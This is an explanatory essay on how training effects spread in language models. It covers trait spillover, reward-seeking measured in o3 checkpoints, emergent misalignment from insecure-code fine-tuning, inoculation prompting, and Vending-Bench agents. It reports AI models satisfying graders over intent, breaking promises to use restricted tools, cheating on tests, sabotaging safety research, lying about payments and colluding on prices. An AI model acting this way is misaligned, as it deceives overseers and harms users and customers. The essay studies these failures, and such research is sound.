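The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet when OpenAI tracked mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. If mentions tripled from 2% to 6% of Nerdy outputs and from 0.02% to 0.06% of other outputs, for example, most goblins would still appear under the Nerdy personality, but the habit would have grown by the same proportion elsewhere. A change like this, in behaviour that training did not target, is a spillover.

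The matching rises are good evidence that the Nerdy training caused the spillover. A more direct test would be to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins, but OpenAI's account does not include such a test.

### Training on the model's own outputs

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate chosen texts, and companies often include outputs from an earlier model or an earlier stage of the same model's training. OpenAI thinks this helped spread the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favoured playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of these outputs then became training examples, which made the model even more likely to use the word. Once the examples included goblins, the habit could persist without the reward.

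OpenAI staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the spread came from reused examples and how much directly from the reward.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Mentions rose again with that model, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions, and published a command for users who preferred to keep them.

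An earlier OpenAI model had a more extreme habit. The pseudonymous writer Janus described it in a 2022 essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, crediting the story to Paul Christiano, who had worked at the company. Researchers had trained the model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended up at a wedding party. The model usually got there plausibly, but at least once it dropped its story and started another about a wedding. The anecdote is second-hand and includes no figures. The failure is also simpler than the goblin one, because the reward for positive sentiment applied to every story, while the Nerdy reward applied only under one set of instructions.

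### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same equation describes a language model during training, with outputs in place of animals. Let p be the probability of an output before a training step and p′ its probability afterwards, and let s be the amount of some trait in that output. The ratio w = p′/p shows how much more or less likely the output has become. The change in the average level of the trait, T, is then

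ΔT = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

E is the average over the outputs, weighted by their old probabilities. The covariance, Cov(w, s), is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The last term accounts for changes in a given output's score s during training. The score can change when researchers measure a trait inside the model, but training doesn't change whether a given sentence mentions a goblin, so here the term is zero.

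The new average is E[ws] and the old one is E[s]. E[w] is 1 because the new probabilities must add up to 1, so the change equals E[ws] − E[w]E[s], which is the covariance of w and s.

Suppose that a model has four possible replies to a question and that the reward depends only on whether a reply is playful.

| Reply | Playful? | Goblin (s) | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
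| A | Yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| D | No | 0 | 25% | 10% | 0.4 |

The grader gives A, B and C the same score, so a goblin earns no extra score. But the share of replies with a goblin rises from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same increase. E[ws] is (1.2 + 1.2)/4 = 0.6, and subtracting 1 × 0.5 leaves 0.1. If goblins had been equally common in playful and plain replies, their share would not have changed.

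Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and compare it to a breeding experiment. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

The Nerdy grader may have given high scores to goblins and other creature metaphors directly, or to a playful style that often included them. OpenAI's comparison does not fully separate these two explanations, and the covariance is positive under both. The equation also doesn't explain why rewarding outputs produced under the Nerdy instructions changed the probabilities of outputs produced without them. That depends on how the model generalises, which can be seen in the ratios but not predicted from them.

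### Following wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, along with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different versions of the training, the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control version had no hints. The researchers trained three models on each version, with 1,600 questions per model.

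They then tested every model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. A hint was influencing a model if the model chose a wrong answer more often when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested the other one. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The wrong hints hardly influenced models trained with no hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

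The likely reason is that copying was a good strategy during training. Copying a hint that is right 50% of the time beats guessing among four options, which is right 25% of the time. Doing the sum would earn more reward, but it is harder for a small model to learn. A larger model that could already do the arithmetic would have less to gain from copying, so the result may not hold for it.

The Price equation accounted for these changes closely. Its estimates, summed over training, differed from the measured effect by less than 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint always decides the answer. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 features inside another small model as it learned to solve word problems. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

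This is bookkeeping and not forecasting, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, because calculating w requires the model's probabilities after the training step as well as before it. They suggest that a developer who finds an unwanted trait growing could subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = task reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer has to know which trait to measure, and few people would have thought to measure goblins before they became a nuisance.

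*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at real forecasts. It starts from the model as it stands after supervised fine-tuning and uses two quantities, how common a behaviour already is and how much better than the alternatives it scores. In each batch of training, the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale grows by

Δθ = c × π × A

where π is the share of outputs that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage in score and c is a constant for the training method. With the same advantage, a behaviour in 20% of outputs therefore gets 20 times as large a push as one in 1%. The report compares predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs, and found that using both quantities gave better predictions of how behaviours would change. A developer could use such a forecast to look for trouble before an expensive run, but only for behaviours that already appear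 in the model's outputs and that someone has thought to count.

### Running right instead of seeking the coin

A habit can also earn a high reward in training because it happens to coincide with what the developer wants. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors described an agent they had trained on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right.

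Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully in the new levels, but it pursued a goal that had matched the intended one only in training. The X-ray network that identified hospitals instead of pneumonia had a similar fault. The usual remedy is to vary the training so the shortcut stops working, for instance by moving the coin.

Some shortcuts keep working however much the training varies. Satisfying the grader, for example, earns a high score whether the task is to collect a coin, write a program or answer a medical question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader always rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves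 identically to a model that follows the developer's intentions, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, called checkpoints. The checkpoints came from a run meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers asked one checkpoint for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4.

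The team chose that example because it was striking. Reading the model's reasoning does not reliably measure the tendency in general, because the model sometimes acts to satisfy the grader without mentioning it. On tests designed to detect reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks which stated that graders reward one way of writing a loop in the Python programming language, while users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

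grader gap = rate when the grader prefers f − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

where f is a feature such as one way of writing the loop. In each case, the other party prefers what the grader does not. If the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

The second copy is needed because a model might use f more often just from reading a lot about it, or from inferring that users like f as well. The researchers put the claims into training documents because a model may not believe a claim in its prompt, or may recognise the claim as a test. One model in their trials sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it.

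Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during o3's training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented EU law. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

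In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
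|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about completing the task did not make it dishonest. The other copy changed sharply, becoming honest almost every time after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership did not. A company that tested only this copy would get excellent results, but the model might stop being honest if it came to expect a different grader, or none.

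To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to favour one party: users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was in favour of its assigned party. A model that another group had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, but a second cheating model changed far less.

Cheating of this kind, called reward hacking, differs from reward-seeking. A model may have learned to mark every difficult software test as "skip" without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it predicts that the grader will reward good behavior. Low rates of cheating are therefore good news but don't rule out reward-seeking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a new benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Across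 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and two recent Claude models at 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated at rates of 10% or more.

A model may also show this tendency only when it expects to be graded. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot when asked in the ordinary way. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader obvious, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do. An obvious grader was enough to make this model apply the standards of a coding exercise to an ethical decision.

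### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay that presents a simple mathematical model, explains how reward-seeking could win out even if it starts rare. On any one task, the average reward is

R = qS + (1 − q)L

where q is the share of outputs that use reward-seeking, S is their average reward and L is the average reward of the rest, which rely on habits suited to that task. Suppose q is 1%, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4. Reward-seeking outputs score better, so training makes them more common. But the model is also improving at the task itself, and if L reaches 0.6 while q is still small, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

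Adding tasks can change whether reward-seeking or task-specific habits become dominant. Suppose that a push towards reward-seeking on one task carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength, while the habits do not carry over at all. With 101 tasks, the push towards reward-seeking on each task is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times what that task alone would provide, while the push towards the habits is unchanged. The essay finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to become dominant, and that the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

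This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to earn more reward than the alternatives on average at the start, and it has to carry over between tasks at least as well as they do. The model also assumes that every output is either reward-seeking or not, and that the effects of different tasks simply add up. The assumption about carrying over between tasks may not hold. Arithmetic and careful reading also help with many tasks and have nothing to do with pleasing a grader, and varied training may strengthen them just as much. The essay warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing them in small language models.

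In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* describes the framework and reports tests on several training methods and models. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. If this prediction is correct, the remedy for the agent that ran right could make a different shortcut more likely.

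### Scoring well without representing reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a model trained with reward need not aim for reward. Training strengthens whatever computations led to a high score, and these may not include any concept of a score. In the extreme case, a model could earn a high reward by memorising a good action for every situation in its training. It would not need to represent a grader, and it would have no way to use documents about graders.

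Højmark and colleagues accept this, so their definition requires a model to represent its grader. Their late o3 checkpoint meets that requirement fairly convincingly, because a memorised habit would not explain a gap of 78 points between two copies that differed only in the documents they had learned from. This result does not show that every highly trained model will do the same.

Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, has proposed that a pattern of reasoning spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces, though how likely the pattern was at the start also matters. The group's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is only one of several motivations that could spread this way, and has no special advantage over the others. For example, a model might instead aim for whatever makes training reinforce one particular action. Models with these different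 motivations could behave alike in training and differ afterwards.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was the first independent attempt to repeat the o3 result on an open model. It applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it does mean that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is not enough, by itself, to produce a measurable reward-seeker.

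## Language models that carry narrow training into unrelated tasks

OpenAI's reward for a playful style gave its models a verbal habit that irritated users but did little harm. Training on a narrow task can also change how a model treats people. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment.

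### Insecure code and harmful advice

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning or comment. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as the researchers expected.

They then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score how harmful each answer was. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. One answer advised a bored user to look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet, and another suggested a hitman to someone tired of their husband. These rates come from a small set of selected questions, so they don't show how often such a model would give harmful answers in ordinary use.

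Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of model for comparison. One kind learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third kind learned from the same insecure code, but in its training data the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as education. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The last comparison is the most informative because only the request differed. It suggests that the flaws in the code mattered less than what they implied about an assistant that would add them without being asked.

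Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later confirmed, in *Conditional misalignment*, that models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate reason behave normally on the usual questions. But GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose. The legitimate reason had confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data.

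Diluting the bad data has a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and ordinary helpful conversations the rest, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python code. In another test, they trained a model on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A company that asked only the standard questions would have judged all these models safe.

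### Cheating, numbers and unusual tastes

Many other kinds of narrow training have the same effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences generated by another copy of the model that had been instructed to be evil. The training data left out the instructions, but the sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the researchers formatted their questions like the training examples.

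Reinforcement learning can produce the effect without any deliberately harmful examples. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors gave models information about ways to cheat on graded tasks, then trained them on tasks where cheating was possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research. This is more worrying than the insecure-code experiment because companies do train models on graded tasks that may have loopholes, whereas they do not set out to train them on flawed code.

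Even harmless data can change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors used facts that were individually harmless but together implied a particular persona.

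The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each kind, they measured

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model's deceptive answers rose from 60% to 80%, Δ would be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The researchers left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not score badly just for giving more of it.

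The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, and size made no clear difference. Newer models may therefore be more resistant, but the highest and lowest scores are both doubtful. Ministral also became worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. The training method reached fewer of the components in Qwen3.8-27B, which may be why it hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset.

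### A character and not only a skill

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays. A language model first learns to imitate a wide range of writers, and later training makes it answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. In 2026 Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic called this account the persona selection model. They described the later training as narrowing a range of possible assistants, much as evidence narrows a range of hypotheses.

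The comparison can be made exact with Bayes' rule. For two possible characters, a malicious assistant and a careful one,

new odds = old odds × (chance that the malicious one writes this answer / chance that the careful one does)

Suppose that the odds of the malicious character start at 1 to 99, and that it would put a security flaw in its code 50% of the time, while the careful character would do so 5% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 10, so after three such answers they are 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the odds barely move. The example shows why the same code could have such different effects, although training doesn't literally do this calculation.

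Some evidence from models' internal activity supports this account. In 2025 Miles Wang and co-authors at OpenAI found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active on prompts unrelated to programming. Other researchers have reduced misalignment by suppressing similar patterns.

In its strong form, the account would mean that training selects one character, which determines everything the model does. Dubiński and colleagues found models that behave like different characters depending on whether a prompt mentions fishing, so a model can at least learn several characters and switch between them. A single bad character also doesn't explain why models misbehave in such different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave exactly the same share of misaligned answers to Betley's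 eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' Δ scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This may be part of the explanation, but Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that had never had any safety training. (That model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, which blurred the boundary between narrow and broad misbehaviour.) *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another proposal, that training finds it easier to make a model behave badly in general than to make it behave badly only when writing code. A model that had to write insecure code but stay helpful elsewhere would need to learn an exception as well as a behaviour. This proposal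 is compatible with the persona account, and might explain why training selects a broad character instead of a narrow habit.

### Measuring spillover across 24 traits

Most of this research starts with harmful training and looks for further harm. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking and care for animals, and tried to strengthen each one separately. They used four methods: telling the model to show the trait, giving it eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning it on 50 examples, and rewarding the trait through reinforcement learning. After each change they measured all 24 traits.

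The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = score for B after strengthening A − score for B before

with scores on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation. In the median experiment, the average shift in the other traits was 0.27 times the shift in the intended one. If training raised cooperation by 2 points, for example, the other 23 traits would typically move by about half a point each, some up and some down. Some of these shifts are unsurprising, since a model that seeks power will probably also resist being switched off.

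Other effects of narrow training would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 points across three models. Training them to claim sentience raised their tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 points, and training them in virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, made them more spiteful.

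The researchers then tested ways to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the actual results, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
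| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Predictions by the model about itself | 0.24 |

The best way to forecast what else training will change is to run the whole experiment on another model first. Telling a model to be cooperative and watching what else changes takes much less work and predicts fairly well. Reasoning about which traits ought to go together gives much worse forecasts, even when a strong model does the reasoning.

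The third row shows that much of the spillover has little to do with the trait being trained. Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, tended to push it back towards its state before it became an assistant, whatever the trait. Fine-tuning it on other traits raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 points on average, so cooperation probably did not cause the whole increase of 0.84. This drift is also some evidence that fine-tuning wears away earlier training.

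Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from complete. Traits moved in groups that partly resemble human personality. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the same trait had quite different side effects, and the training method should matter little if training only selected a character. The study used small datasets and ran each experiment once, so individual results such as the one about virtue ethics need repeating.

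### Good behaviour that spreads

Spillover can also be useful. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour in one subject would improve a model's behaviour in others. They trained two models with reinforcement learning, using identical data for 95% of the computing time. For the remaining 5%, one model trained on more of the usual tasks and the other on conversations about health, where it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution.

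In one conversation of this kind, a user is writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and asks whether a study the model cited earlier exists. The grader rewards the model for withdrawing the claim and stating only what the user can check.

The researchers then ran 19 tests unrelated to health. The model trained on health conversations did better on 17 of them, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on one. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On a test based on Betley's questions, it scored 0.877 compared with 0.840, a difference that could be due to chance.

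A further experiment used conversations from many subjects. When the researchers kept these conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked, so the gains came from what the grader rewarded, not from the topics. The version rewarded for good traits also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations, where it usually isn't. The model still did better when the researchers left refusals out of the comparison.

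These results suggest that the spread of training beyond its subject is not in itself a fault. Without it, a developer would have to teach honesty separately for medicine, law, programming and everything else people ask about. The standard of honesty that spread from the health conversations applies in much the same way elsewhere, since inventing a medical study and faking a test result are both dishonest. The right amount of caution varies more by subject, because a warning that suits someone about to stop taking a sedative would annoy someone choosing a film.

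Rewarding a model for good traits may also limit how far later bad training spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues took the model trained on many subjects and fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers became much worse, but its score on the test based on Betley's questions fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The comparison model had also missed the ordinary part of the reinforcement learning, so the rewards for good traits may not fully explain the difference.

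### Inoculation prompting

Developers need a way to choose which trained behaviours carry over to other tasks. One simple method is inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

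The likely reason is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. In fine-tuning, the push to raise the model's score for each word in an example is proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gave that word. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% after an ordinary question, and 90% after an instruction to speak Spanish. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The instruction does nothing to make capitals more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

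Tan and colleagues used the same method against emergent misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, on cheating and on unpopular tastes, each time adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the instruction, these models showed much less broad misalignment than models trained without it, but they still had the narrow habit. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not the flaws did not reduce the broad misalignment.

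Nevan Wichers and co-authors independently developed the idea in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They used it to reduce cheating, flattery and toxic language, and found that the instructions that most reliably produce the bad behaviour before training tend to work best. A developer can therefore compare instructions before starting a training run. But, as with a penalty in the reward, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name.

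Researchers have also tried to build the protection into other parts of training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) uses a small set of additional weights instead of an instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one of its models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a similar model without the protection. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well on unrelated questions and better on risky advice itself.

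Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the training prompt, even when those prompts were innocent or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation to train its commercial models, probably under conditions closer to these milder cases. Developers who use inoculation should test their models with prompts that resemble the training data as well as with ordinary questions.

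### Language models in charge of a shop

Training a model to be helpful can also cause problems when a company gives it a different job. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving discounts and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic suggested that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to agree to requests.

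Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of the job. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500, charged it $2 a day and scored it on its final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But in its worst run, the model acted as if its stock had arrived when it had not, declared the business closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These early failures came mostly from losing track of events, and better models have since made other problems easier to see.

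In a later version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Their instructions tell them to run a profitable business, and neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty or price-fixing. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 models. It classifies 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, with some in every simulation.

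About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false statements, many of them about payments. The models could have checked every false claim about a payment against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases the model had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. The researchers could not tell how many of the false statements were deliberate. Attempts at collusion made up about 21% of the misaligned emails, or roughly 70. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that they and two other sellers charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. Claude's reasoning shows that it had planned to contact its rival about prices. Price agreements like this are illegal between real competitors in the United States and the European Union.

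More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails. But the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the other model had recently sent one, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock. The link with stock was weaker when different models classified the emails.

Project Vend and the simulations used different models, and the office shop had human customers while the emails went to rivals, so they don't show that one kind of training makes a model generous and another makes it greedy. The price-fixing may not even have come from too little helpfulness. The email to Gemini 3 Pro is friendly, mentions keeping margins healthy for everyone and offers to share supplier contacts. This would be good teamwork among colleagues, but it costs customers money when competing shops do it. The instructions did not specify which standard applied, and Li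 and colleagues did not test whether a sentence forbidding price agreements would have prevented them.

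## Why narrow measures spread and what they damage

In the cases so far, hospitals wanted to find the patients who needed help, and Arkansas wanted a consistent way to share out home care. Both used a number that already existed. Few of the people involved meant to replace one standard of success with another. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have studied why such numbers appeal to people, and economists and computer scientists have worked out what happens to the things the numbers leave out.

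### Numbers made for strangers

In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), the historian Theodore Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance". Informal judgement works best in groups whose members know and trust one another. People who have to convince outsiders need something outsiders can check, such as a number calculated by fixed rules.

*The Limits of Data*, an essay by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in *Issues in Science and Technology*, builds on Porter's work. Nguyen gives each student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments depend on what the student was trying to do and on months of shared discussion, so a future nurse and a future journalist get different advice. A distant admissions office can't average thousands of such comments. It can average the grades only because they leave out everything particular to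 the student.

Land measurement involved a similar trade-off. A "hide" was the amount of land that would support an average family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish in the rivers and the deer in the woods. Officials far away can check a figure in acres much more easily, but they can't learn from it how many people the land will feed. Societies tended to give up measures like the hide when central bureaucracies took over from local government.

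Stephen Downes, who writes about education, objects that this trade-off applies only to data pooled from many people in many settings, and that someone who studies one person in one setting can keep the context. A patient's diary of her own symptoms does keep it, for example. But the details that make the diary useful to her doctor also make it hard for anyone else to use, so the objection is little help to people who want a measure they can transfer.

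### Distrust and cost-benefit analysis

Porter argues that distrust from others often leads people to adopt strict numerical rules. One of his examples is cost-benefit analysis, which engineers in the US Army Corps of Engineers developed before economists took it over. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Railways and electricity companies, which didn't want to compete with public canals and dams, attacked the Corps's figures in Congress.

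The Corps also had a federal rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would do more for irrigation or for flood control, but each agency had its own way of measuring benefits, and they got contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods, and agencies increasingly recruited economists to apply them.

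American accountants had a similar experience in the 1920s and 1930s. Their leaders argued that a company's figures are misleading without expert interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and mostly got them. Arkansas officials who distrusted nurses' discretion later made a similar choice to standardize.

Strict rules have the advantage of enforcing "a kind of equality", as Porter says in Triple Canopy's interview *the greatest number*, because nobody can get special treatment. But they also limit what counts as evidence. In Nguyen's example of a new overpass, planners can estimate how much time drivers will save, but the damage to a neighbourhood that the road cuts in two is much harder to quantify.

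### The price of a new measure

People also reuse measures because it is easier than making new ones. Nguyen once asked researchers developing AI to make "good art" how they had defined it. They had used Netflix data on how many hours people spent watching. He objected that this measure might reward addictive programmes, and they replied that they would gladly use a better large dataset if he could show them one.

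Suppose a hospital can develop its own measure of patients' needs for $500,000 or adapt an insurer's forecast for $50,000. If the forecast's poor fit would cause $100,000 of harm, adapting it is the better choice overall. If it would cause $1 million of harm, the new measure is worth its price. But the hospital will still save money by adapting the forecast if it bears less than 45% of that harm and patients bear the rest.

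Explicit rules also reduce labour costs. Nguyen cites the historian Lorraine Daston, who argues that organisations originally replaced expert judgement with step-by-step rules so that cheaper, less skilled workers could do the job. In her view, such rules work well only where circumstances change little. An organisation that moves a rule to a new domain therefore loses some of the conditions that made the rule reliable.

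### One scale for unlike things

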